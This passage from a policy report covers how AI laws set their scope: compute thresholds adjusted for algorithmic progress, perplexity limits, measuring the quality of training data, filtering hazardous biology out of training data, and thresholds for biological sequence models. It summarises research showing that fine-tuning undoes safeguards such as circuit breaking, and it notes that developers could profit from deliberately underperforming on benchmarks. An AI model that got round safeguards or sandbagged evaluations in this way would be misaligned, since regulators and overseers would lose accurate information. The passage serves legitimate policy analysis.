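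Real algorithms surely lie somewhere between the two models. But if gains do depend on scale, a threshold lowered at the pace of frontier progress will fall too fast and cover more and more small runs whose developers never received the full benefit of those gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. A legislature would therefore need to know g for runs near its own threshold, and g would change as the threshold fell.

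A small-scale example supports the same conclusion. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). By early 2026, nanochat, an open project led by Andrej Karpathy, could exceed GPT-2's score on a combination of 22 tests for about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, through both cheaper hardware and better methods. A threshold that fell 60-fold a year would reach 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP after four years. The $73 run, which took three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, would exceed that nearly fourfold even if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed.

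This is hard to reconcile with MIRI's estimate, though the two measure different things. GPT-2 is far weaker than the models MIRI studied, and MIRI included post-training. Some recent small models were also trained on the outputs of stronger ones, which adds capability without a better algorithm. If that and better data explain much of how quickly small models have caught up, the transformer's history is a poor guide to how soon small developers will reach today's best models.

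Secrecy also makes g less accurate for individual developers, because g is an average over the field. It will be too high for developers who lack the newest methods and too low for one with a private advantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how smaller developers catch up with the leaders, and assumes that improvements in hardware, algorithms and data benefit everyone. It notes that if a leading company kept an innovation to itself, catching up could slow considerably, although it would continue in the long run as long as some progress was shared.

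Magic, a small company, now claims such an advantage. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $500,000. Magic puts the compute at about half of GPT-3's, or around 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. These are the company's own results, and the comparison may look less favorable on other tests. If they hold up, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that had fallen sixfold a year for three years would still be about three times too high to cover the run.

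### Loss or benchmarks

Any estimate of g depends on whether researchers measure performance by loss, which is the model's error in predicting text, or by benchmark scores. Heim and Koessler note that loss is easier to measure and improves more smoothly with compute, but may not reflect a model's effect on the world. If it doesn't, effective compute based on loss tracks risk no better than plain compute, even though it appears to. Benchmark scores are closer to what a law is concerned with, but they can jump suddenly.

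In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in late 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a form of loss, and agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models better. Lower scores mean better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and it began to get groundbreaking results after moving to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

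A limit on loss would appeal to a regulator because it would account for better algorithms and better pre-training data without an estimate of g. A run that reached 0.76 would count the same however much compute it used. However, Pachocki gives no evidence that particular scores mark particular dangers, and he says it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores.

The biggest weakness is that loss doesn't reflect many of the improvements made after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 on OpenAI's graph, though it came almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to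 reasoning models. A threshold adjusted only for reductions in loss would not have accounted for most of that progress.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company splits text into tokens in its own way and tests on its own data. OpenAI's figures measure how well a model predicts the company's internal code. Microsoft could report a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies may need to report error per byte of text instead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and notes that Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date.

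With benchmarks, a regulator could lower the threshold by formula as scores rise. Suppose it places all models on one scale, as Ho and colleagues did, and finds that ten times the compute raises a score by b points. If models trained with the same compute as before now score d points higher, the new threshold is

T_new = T_old × 10^(−d/b)

With b = 10 and d = 5, the threshold falls by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, from 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator need not assume a steady yearly gain, and the threshold falls faster if progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues found that their scale could detect rapid accelerations.

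But this formula uses general benchmarks as a proxy for danger, and it gives developers a new reason to score badly. If low scores keep the threshold high, a company whose next training run falls just below it benefits from underperforming on the tests. A company that tunes its models to the benchmarks lowers the threshold and brings other developers into scope.

Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for reasons beyond the choice of measure. When they wrote in 2024, only a few papers had tried to measure algorithmic efficiency. Researchers had not agreed whether to test a model before or after fine-tuning, or which prompting techniques to allow, and each choice can change the result a great deal. A model's effective compute is known only after someone has tested the model, so it cannot serve as an early filter. Checking it may require confidential information,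 and publishing it could reveal a company's progress on algorithms to its competitors.

They see a use for effective compute inside companies, which have the models and tools to measure it and can use it to decide when to pause a training run for testing. They also think that with more research it could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Their objections are strongest against calculating effective compute separately for each model. Lowering the threshold by a common factor would add no work for developers, who would still only count operations. But the regulator would have to choose the factor, and the range from 3 to 60 suggests that the regulator could not yet justify a precise one.

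### Keeping capability constant or keeping small developers out

Even with a perfect estimate of g, regulators would face what Heim and Koessler call a regulatory dilemma. Better algorithms can be a reason to move the threshold in either direction. Lowering it as algorithms improve keeps it at the same level of capability, but brings startups and universities into scope and gives the regulator more reports to check. If the threshold stays the same or rises, the rule covers fewer developers and misses models as capable as those it was written to catch.

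The number of models in scope will grow even if legislators leave the threshold unchanged. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Epoch AI projects that over 200 models will have passed it by 2030. A threshold lowered to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would cover all of these and many more. The Center considers even 200 far from what legislators intended, and wants the definition to keep covering only a relatively small number of models as technology advances.

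A threshold can also rise automatically. Heim and Koessler describe one tied to the largest training run so far, or to a tenth of it. At the fourfold annual growth in training compute that they report, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that rose with the largest runs would reach 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP in three years. If it were instead lowered to match a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, it would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The two results differ by a factor of more than 1,700 because the first rule follows the state of the art and the second follows a fixed level of danger.

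A legislature concerned with danger does not have to lower the threshold at the full rate of g. Heim and Koessler treat that rate as an upper limit, since society may become better at coping with a given capability, and AI may help defenders as much as attackers. Regulators may also learn that models of a certain size are safe. Any of these would justify lowering the threshold more slowly or even raising it. More numerous or more skilled malicious actors could have the opposite effect.

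Under the EU's Act, the Commission must consider "increased hardware efficiency" along with algorithmic improvements when it revises the threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect that including hardware efficiency was a misunderstanding, because cheaper operations let more developers afford a large run but don't contribute more to a model. Raising the threshold for that reason would reduce the burden on those developers but expose the public to more risk.

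A law could ease the dilemma by covering small developers but requiring less of them. California applies its strictest rules only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's act originally set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs instead, but the legislature removed it in March 2026. Under either approach, a small company's cheap model is exempt from the heavier duties even if it is dangerous. Lowering the threshold would still help if developers just above it had only light duties, such as notifying the regulator and describing the training method, because officials would then know that the model existed.

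### Bringing research on algorithms into scope

All these adjustments respond to better algorithms after someone has found them. A law could also cover the research itself, and the prospect of AI systems doing that research makes this more urgent. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce many fundamental advances in pre-training in quick succession as soon as 2027. If that happened, a threshold reviewed once a year would be out of date for most of the year.

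The idea has grown out of proposals to "pace" AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the word to mean influencing when developers in a given jurisdiction build systems above a specified level of capability. California Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations on AI include a cap on the speed of automated research and development, but only as a vague possible future action, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*.

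*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for legislation or voluntary commitments that would limit how much compute AI companies spend on making AI more capable. Restricting the activities it covers is meant to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel or change their work to avoid the limit. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even where they disagree about how useful it is.

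Counting everything an AI company does would satisfy all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety research and on giving outsiders access to models, which spreads power and lets more people learn what the models can do. They would rather count some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up progress. If the definition proves hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development.

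They do not claim to have found the true boundary between research that improves capabilities and other research, and they consider it too fuzzy to draw perfectly. Safety work can easily fall on both sides. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Officials would need detailed records of a company's workloads to examine what its chips were doing.

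The most doubtful part of the proposal is its assumption that activities using little compute are negligible. A researcher can think of a better training method without using any chips, and Pachocki notes that the field has often missed simple insights for years. But an idea is of little use until someone has tested it, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that some gains are hard even to discover without large experiments. If that is right, limiting compute would slow the search for better algorithms as well as their use, though it would do much less if the next important method works at small scale.

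Caputo's warning that controls on algorithmic ideas would stifle research applies only in part to Westover and Sheffield's proposal, which would limit the compute a company spends on experiments but leave its researchers free to think and publish. Still, a strict limit would hold back useful research as well as dangerous research, and it would give officials considerable power over what a company studies. The proposal is aimed at AI companies with large amounts of compute to divide among projects. It could delay the discoveries that smaller developers later copy, but a small developer that already had an efficient method could train a dangerous model without using enough compute to be affected by the limit.

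## Assessing the training data

If better data accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress, as Epoch AI suspects, regulators need a way to assess training data. The term "data quality" usually covers two properties that need different tests. One is how much general capability a dataset yields per unit of compute. The other is whether it contains material that confers a particular dangerous capability.

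Training data can affect a model's general capability and its dangerous knowledge separately. Clear, varied text with no advanced biology could produce an efficient general model that knows little about pathogens, while a collection of laboratory protocols could make a model more dangerous without raising its scores on general benchmarks.

### Expressing quality as compute

Reading samples of a dataset is a poor way to judge how much a model will learn from it. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that human judgements of quality had only limited value in picking out good training text. A better way to compare two datasets is to train a model on each, keeping the model size, number of tokens, code and settings the same. If one model scores higher on a set of tests by more than chance would explain, its data is better for those tests.

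The researcher can then convert the difference into compute. This takes several runs on a reference dataset, each with a different amount of compute, to show how the score rises. If a new dataset reaches some score with C operations, and the reference dataset needs C_ref to reach the same score, the new dataset's advantage is

q = C_ref / C

and the run on the new dataset has an effective compute of C × q. Model B in the earlier example, whose better data added another half, had a q of 1.5.

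Li and colleagues built a public testbed for comparing training datasets. They collected 240 trillion tokens of web text and fixed the training recipe at five scales, with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Anyone can select a dataset from the pool, train on it and run 53 standard tests. In their own 416 experiments, the most effective step was to score every page with a simple text classifier and keep the best tenth. The classifier gave higher scores to pages resembling answers to instructions and popular explanations of difficult subjects. Changing the details of this filter moved a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, from 35 to 44 percent without changing the number of training operations.

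Li and colleagues named the resulting dataset DCLM-Baseline and compared it with FineWeb-Edu, another public dataset, which consists of educational web pages. All four models below have about 7 billion parameters. The averages are scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score, while the MMLU scores are plain accuracy.

| Dataset | Training tokens | Average of 22 core tests | Average of all 53 tests | MMLU |
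|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 22.1 | 26.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 24.5 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 44.1 | 25.0 | 38.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 | 31.8 | 50.8 |

DCLM-Baseline did better with 140 billion tokens than FineWeb-Edu did with twice as many, so q is more than 2. On the core tests, doubling the compute on FineWeb-Edu raised the score by 3.2 points, and DCLM-Baseline was 5.4 points ahead at equal compute. That lead is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings, or a q of roughly 3.2. The same calculation gives 2.3 for all 53 tests and 2.1 for MMLU. These estimates are imprecise because they rely on a single doubling, and the lowest MMLU score is barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Still, two good public datasets from the same year can evidently differ by a factor of two or three, depending on the test.

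The best-known figures from this work are larger. With a seventh of the compute, the DCLM-Baseline model trained on 280 billion tokens beat Meta's Llama 2 7B by 5 points on MMLU, but Llama 2 scored higher on the average of all 53 tests, 34.1 to 31.8. A longer run on 2.6 trillion tokens came within 3 points of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, and within 1 point on the 53-test average, with 6.6 times less compute. These comparisons are less controlled, because Meta used its own training recipe. For the longer run, Li and colleagues also added collections of code and mathematics and averaged two versions of the finished model, so part of the 6.6-fold reduction in compute comes from changes other than the web data.

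Microsoft had used its phi models to make the case for small, carefully chosen datasets a year earlier. The first, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained to write Python on about 7 billion tokens. These were web code that a classifier had selected for its educational value, and textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. Phi-1 solved about half the problems in a standard programming test and beat much larger models. But Microsoft did not release the data, and critics suspected that some of it was too close to the test. In Li and colleagues' tables, the later Phi-3 7B scores 69.9 on MMLU, against 66.2 for Llama 3 8B. But Li and colleagues list the size of Phi-3's training set as unknown, so nobody could use the comparison to calculate a q.

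A regulator that adjusted for data would also have to avoid counting the same improvement twice. The yearly gain g, by which a legislature might lower its threshold, already includes the average improvement in datasets. If officials lower the threshold by g and also multiply a developer's compute by q, they have to use a typical dataset from the same year as the reference dataset, so that q measures only how much better the developer's data is than typical data that year.

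### What small comparisons miss

Researchers make these comparisons with small models, which take less compute to train, but the better dataset for a small model may not be the better one for a large model. In Li and colleagues' tests of ten ways of selecting data, the scores of models with 1.4 billion parameters correlated closely with those of models with 6.9 billion (r = 0.956). The scores of models with 412 million parameters correlated less closely with those of the 6.9-billion-parameter models (r = 0.838).

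Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested this more thoroughly. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether smaller models ranked the two in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models did. Models with 150 million parameters, which need about 2 percent of the compute of the largest models, picked the better dataset about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some errors probably matter little, since two nearly equal datasets are easy to put in the wrong order, and identical runs on the same data could differ by a couple of percentage points.

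Other errors arise because one dataset overtakes another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues saw the trend lines cross frequently, though they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, but none predicted the better dataset more efficiently than ranking the datasets at one size.

The method works much better for some abilities than for others. Very small models could be used to predict which dataset would give better results on an easy science test, but the predictions for two mathematics tests were close to guesswork. Programming results were also unpredictable until the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer instead of counting right answers, which raised the success rate of the predictions to about 80 percent. This is a serious limitation for a law about dangerous abilities,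 because if small models cannot show which dataset is better for school mathematics, they are unlikely to show which is better for planning a cyberattack.

The largest of Li and colleagues' five standard scales takes 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/9,000 of the American state threshold, and results at that scale don't guarantee the same q in a frontier run. Strict filtering can also reduce q in longer runs because it leaves less text. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion. A run of that length on DCLM-Baseline would go through the dataset about four times, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text.

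Test questions that leak into web text can also make a dataset look better than it is. Li and colleagues checked for this by removing passages that matched two of their tests, then retraining. The scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, so copied questions do not explain their gains on those two. The check can miss paraphrased questions, though. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay, also warns against generating training data in the type and format of a benchmark. The model then does well on the test without having seen any answers, but disappoints its users.

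Whether a source improves a dataset depends on what else is in it, so a regulator could not infer a dataset's quality from a list of respectable sources. Li and colleagues added Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code to several collections of web pages. The additions raised the core score of an older web dataset from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered DCLM-Baseline's from 31.1 to 29.9.

### Removing hazardous text

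The most direct evidence on whether a dataset gives a model a particular dangerous capability comes from experiments in which researchers remove hazardous text before training and check what the model fails to learn. General tests show little about this.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, or about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. One model was trained on the full dataset, and the others on data filtered to remove documents on biology that could help with both medicine and weapons. The simplest filter removed any document with two or more terms from a list, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective filter, used for part of the data, passed flagged documents to a classifier that kept many of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used in training.

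The filtered models did much worse on questions about weapons-related biology. They scored no better than chance on a version of the test where they could not compare the answer choices. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension were not noticeably worse.

The filtered models also resisted learning the kind of text they had missed, even after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. Existing safeguards that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid it, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This matters for a rule on scope because companies routinely fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, and a model that seemed safe because of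 circuit breaking could become dangerous without anyone intending it.

The attack was small in absolute terms, using about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training and taking around 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to do this could easily continue for longer. They think good data would be harder to obtain, and note that the harmless test questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

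The filtered models could still use hazardous information they were given. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, these models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A model that can search the web or a private database may therefore have abilities that nobody could infer from its training data.

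Filtering also does not seem to work for every kind of danger. Earlier attempts to remove toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. If they are right, filtering would probably do less against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, because much of the skill of attacking software comes from ordinary programming, and developers are not going to remove code from their datasets.

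*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measured the effect of filtering in units of compute. Its models, with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the paper tested whether filtering could remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. It compared deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases within them. Deleting documents left the largest model as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less compute. When only the medical words and phrases were hidden, the equivalent unfiltered model used more than 7,000 times less compute.

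The larger figure, a factor of 7,000, needs some caution because the models span about two orders of magnitude in compute, so it appears to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model trained. It also measures how well the model predicts text, not its practical ability. But filtering also made the model's answers to medical questions far worse, and it scored near chance on questions from two medical licensing and entrance exams. Its performance fell slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for using it on frontier models, although those are vastly larger than any model in the experiment.

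These results mean that a training run has a different effective compute for each ability, and the differences can be much larger than the factor of two or three between good general datasets. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and filters out hazardous biology well enough to set the model back by a factor of 30 in that field. The model's effective compute is still 2 × 10^26 FLOP for programming but only 6.7 × 10^24 for hazardous biology. The American state laws would cover the model with or without the filtering.

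Regulators worry more about the opposite case, in which a developer adds many more such documents to a small model's training data. These experiments show that a model trained without certain documents lacks certain knowledge, but they do not show how dangerous a small model becomes with many more of them. Answering exam questions is also very different from helping someone in a laboratory.

### Gupta and colleagues' case for regulating data

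Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, argue that a model is dangerous only in combination with particular data and a particular use, so rules based only on parameter or operation counts target the wrong thing. They define data as anything a model receives during training or use, which would include the supplied passages that defeated O'Brien and colleagues' filters.

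Data can create risk in two ways. A model may retrieve sensitive information that it has memorised or been given access to, or it may derive new sensitive information by combining harmless pieces. Retrieval is a risk even when sensitive material is a tiny fraction of the dataset, because models are more likely to memorise unusual items than typical ones. Adding ordinary text therefore does not reliably reduce the risk. Derivation is harder to regulate because it can happen even when no single document in the dataset is sensitive.

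Their main evidence that small models can match large ones comes from image segmentation, the task of dividing a picture into labelled objects. A specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard test, while a general model with 3 billion scored 73.4. This supports their criticism of parameter counts, but the two models also differ in design and purpose, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to data. Nor does it show that a small general-purpose model could be dangerous. Another of their examples comes closer to showing this. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, fine-tuned to use supplied documents, answered questions better than GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 is otherwise much stronger.

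Gupta and colleagues would first extend existing law on sensitive data, such as personal and classified information, to its use in training. They also want standard documentation of what each dataset contains and where it came from, with a ranking of risky kinds of information. They would then measure how a model's performance depends on both size and data. They expect a model to need a certain size before it can write fluently, after which better data improves its answers more than further growth does. A regulator who could locate that point for a given task would know when to worry about the dataset rather than the model's size.

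Training data has no standard unit of measurement. Gupta and colleagues criticise other definitions for referring to "large" amounts of data without a number, but admit that it is unclear what counts as one data point. Counting tokens or bytes measures only quantity. Equivalent compute also measures quality, but its value changes with the reference dataset, the tests and the size of the models. Hazardous content has no comparable unit, and the amount found depends on how strict the filter is. O'Brien and colleagues' word list flagged 8.4 percent of documents, many of which their classifier would have kept.

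Existing law would not fill the gap either. Some kinds of data are already illegal to hold, and banning their use in training would be simple. But most of the text that O'Brien and colleagues removed was presumably legitimate published science, which anyone may read.

### Hausenloy and colleagues' controls on the supply of data

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, propose controls on the companies and people who produce, collect, sell and train on data. Their five main mechanisms are these:

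- Publishers of dangerous information would embed secret markers in it, and developers would have to search their datasets for the markers and remove the text around them.
- Developers would have to filter harmful material out of their training data.
- Developers and data vendors would report their datasets to a government auditor.
- Both would have to protect datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, against theft.
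- Vendors would verify the identity of customers who buy large or sensitive datasets.

They would introduce these in stages, starting with the markers to find out how much unauthorised use occurs. Reporting and identity checks would follow, then compulsory filtering and security if they proved necessary.

Companies will object to reporting because their datasets are trade secrets. Li and colleagues note that even developers who release their models, such as Meta and Mistral, describe their training data only in coarse terms. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that strict security can protect what companies submit, but they also warn that a thief with a model's training data could build a similar model. A government archive holding every leading company's datasets would be an extremely attractive target. This is a good reason to ask companies only for a description of their data and give auditors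 the right to inspect the data where it is held.

A more basic problem, which Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, is that data is hard to control. Training a large model takes buildings full of chips, but a dataset fits on hard drives and can be copied at almost no cost. Once a dangerous collection has leaked, nobody can recall it. Someone who wants to keep marked text could find and delete the markers. Developers can also produce synthetic data in private, without a publisher or vendor who might notice. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that rivals can copy a company's data advantage by training on its model's outputs.

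These objections are strong against any attempt to keep data away from a determined wrongdoer, but weaker against reporting, which, like most regulation, relies on companies that intend to obey the law. A developer that copied or generated its data still knows that it did and can report it.

The proposal is also weak as a way to define scope because, at least initially, it would require reports only from developers above a threshold for large models. Hausenloy and colleagues include this limit to spare small companies, but it means the reports would cover models that the law already covers and miss a small run with unusually potent data. Only the identity checks might reveal such a run, and only if the developer bought its data.

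### What a developer could declare

A declaration would be more useful for determining scope if it were short enough for small developers to complete. The table lists what it could contain.

| Subject | What the developer would state |
|---|---|
| Size | The amount of distinct text in bytes and tokens, and how many tokens the model saw at each stage of training |
| Sources | Approximate shares from web pages, purchased or licensed collections, users and other models |
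| Selection | How the developer filtered for quality, and what share of the text it kept |
| Yield | Scores of a standard small model trained on a random sample, next to scores for a reference dataset |
| Hazardous fields | Any specialist collection, including biological sequence data, that the developer added or gave extra weight in fields named by the regulator |
| Removal | What kinds of text the developer tried to remove, by what method, how much it removed, and how it tested the result |
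| Later data | Collections used for fine-tuning, and databases that the model can search when in use |

The entries on size, sources and selection are close to what Hausenloy and colleagues want developers to report, and developers should have most of this information from preparing the data. Reporting both the amount of distinct text and the number of tokens seen in training would show how often the data was repeated. Asking for bytes as well as tokens allows comparison between models that use different tokenizers.

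The entry on yield would take a modest amount of work. Li and colleagues' standard run for a 1.4-billion-parameter model takes 240 hours on one H100 chip, which costs $720 at $3 an hour, about the rate the nanochat project paid. Many developers already make such comparisons when choosing their data. A regulator would publish the recipe and the reference scores, and an unusually high result would be a reason to look more closely at a run below the compute threshold. An ordinary result would not prove much, because many abilities can't be predicted from small models. The developer would have an incentive to submit a poor sample, so an auditor should be able to draw one at random.

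The questions about removal respond to a gap that O'Brien and colleagues identified in 2025. Several leading developers had said that they filtered harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method or how they judged the result. A developer can answer these questions without revealing the rest of its dataset. It should give the answers to the regulator in confidence but leave out the removed text, since everything a good filter catches would be valuable to people who intend harm. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the text they had filtered out.

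Nobody should have to filter data just to complete the form. A small developer could truthfully answer that it had removed nothing. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost roughly $8,600 at the same hourly price. A frontier company could easily afford that, but it would be a real expense for a university group.

Officials can ask developers about their training data, but checking the answers is harder. Hausenloy and colleagues describe an emerging technique called proof of training data, which would let an auditor verify that a model was trained on the dataset its developer declared. Until the technique is dependable, officials would have to rely on inspections, information from former employees and penalties for false statements.

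For models below the compute threshold, the question about hazardous fields is the most worth asking. A developer training a small model on ordinary web text could answer it in a sentence. A developer that has bought or assembled a large specialist collection in one of those fields would know it had, and could describe the collection before training, while there is still time to decide whether the model needs testing.

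## Setting the scope for biological models

A declaration that includes questions about specialist collections treats some data as more worrying than the rest. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further by making the type of data part of the threshold. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but the threshold for models that used "primarily biological sequence data" was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump later revoked the order, and its biological threshold remains the only case in which a government tied scope to the type of data a model is trained on.

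Biological sequences are strings of letters. DNA uses four letters, and proteins use twenty, one for each amino acid they are built from. A model can learn to predict the next letter or a hidden one, much as a language model learns to predict text. The same formula, C = 6 × N × D, gives its training compute.

### What the order covered

Under the order (Federal Register, 2023), a company whose model passed either threshold had to report its training plans, security measures and red-teaming results. Both thresholds were temporary, applying until the Secretary of Commerce set better conditions. The requirement applied to "companies", although the next paragraph, on computing clusters, also names individuals and other organizations. Read literally, the order did not require these reports from universities, which build most biological models.

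The threshold for biological models is probably lower because these models are small. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. A single threshold of 10^26 would have missed all of them.

Heim and Koessler distinguish these specialised tools from language models trained on sequences. A biological design tool does a particular job, such as proposing a protein that will bind to a chosen target. A sequence model, such as ESM3 for proteins or Evo 2 for DNA, learns general patterns from very many proteins or genomes, and researchers then adapt it to many jobs. The two overlap, since many tools that predict protein structures are adapted sequence models.

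The order's wording fits sequence models better than the many specialised tools that learn from the three-dimensional structures of proteins. A developer could argue that structures are not "sequence data". The order's interim reporting rule on biological weapons also focused on the risk of lowering the barrier to entry for non-state actors, which is mainly a worry about chatbots. In a comment to the US standards agency NIST, SecureBio warned that design tools could instead raise the "ceiling" of harm by helping skilled people make something worse than occurs in nature.

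### The meaning of "primarily"

Suppose a developer trains a model with 25 billion parameters on English text and DNA. The text comes to 600 billion tokens. The DNA comes to 400 billion letters, each a separate token, and the model reads all of it twice. Training takes

6 × (2.5 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is above the biological threshold and far below the general one. Whether the order would have covered this model depends on how one measures the share of DNA.

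| Way of counting | DNA | Total | Share | "Primarily" biological? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read in training | 800 billion | 1,400 billion | 57% | Yes |
| Distinct tokens | 400 billion | 1,000 billion | 40% | No |
| Characters read, at about four per text token | 800 billion | 3,200 billion | 25% | No |

The second answer changes again if "primarily" means the largest single share and the developer counts web pages and code as separate kinds of text.

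Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* pointed out in 2024 that this wording left a gap. Galactica-120B, a language model trained mostly on text but also on two large biological databases, used more than 10^23 operations. The rule probably did not cover it, because biological data was a minority of its training data. The ten trillion tokens used to train a 10^25 FLOP model could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still not be primarily biological data. Such a model might match or outperform smaller, purely biological models that the rule did cover.

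A drafter could close this gap by counting only the operations used to train on biological data, calculated as 6 × N × D_bio. For the model in the table, that comes to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would be in scope however much text the developer added. If the 7 billion proteins averaged 200 amino acids, they would make up 14 percent of the larger model's tokens and account for 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. However, this rule would also cover any model trained with 10^25 FLOP if biological sequences made up more than 1 percent of its data.

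### Models near the line

Epoch AI checked nearly a hundred biological models in 2024 and found only one above the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B used about six times that amount. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap built it, so an American order could hardly reach it. More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

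Epoch AI also found that training compute had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over six years, a rate that would soon have brought many more models into scope. But a later, larger survey, Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found that growth was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed markedly. If the largest runs had kept growing eightfold a year after xTrimoPGLM-100B finished training in mid-2023, they would have reached nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP by February 2025. Evo 2, the largest model released that month, used about a ninth of that.

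Most of the figures below come from a comparison by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The figures for the smaller Evo 2 and for EDEN, a family of DNA models, come from the 6ND formula. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* gives the size and token count used for EDEN.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
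|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 40B | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22.5 |
| EDEN, largest version | 28 billion | 9.7 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 16 |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 771 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10.7 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| Evo 2 7B | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10^22 | 0.94 |

None of these would come near the European threshold of 10^25. The formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 for ESM3, less than half the listed figure, probably because the model was trained on its data more than once.

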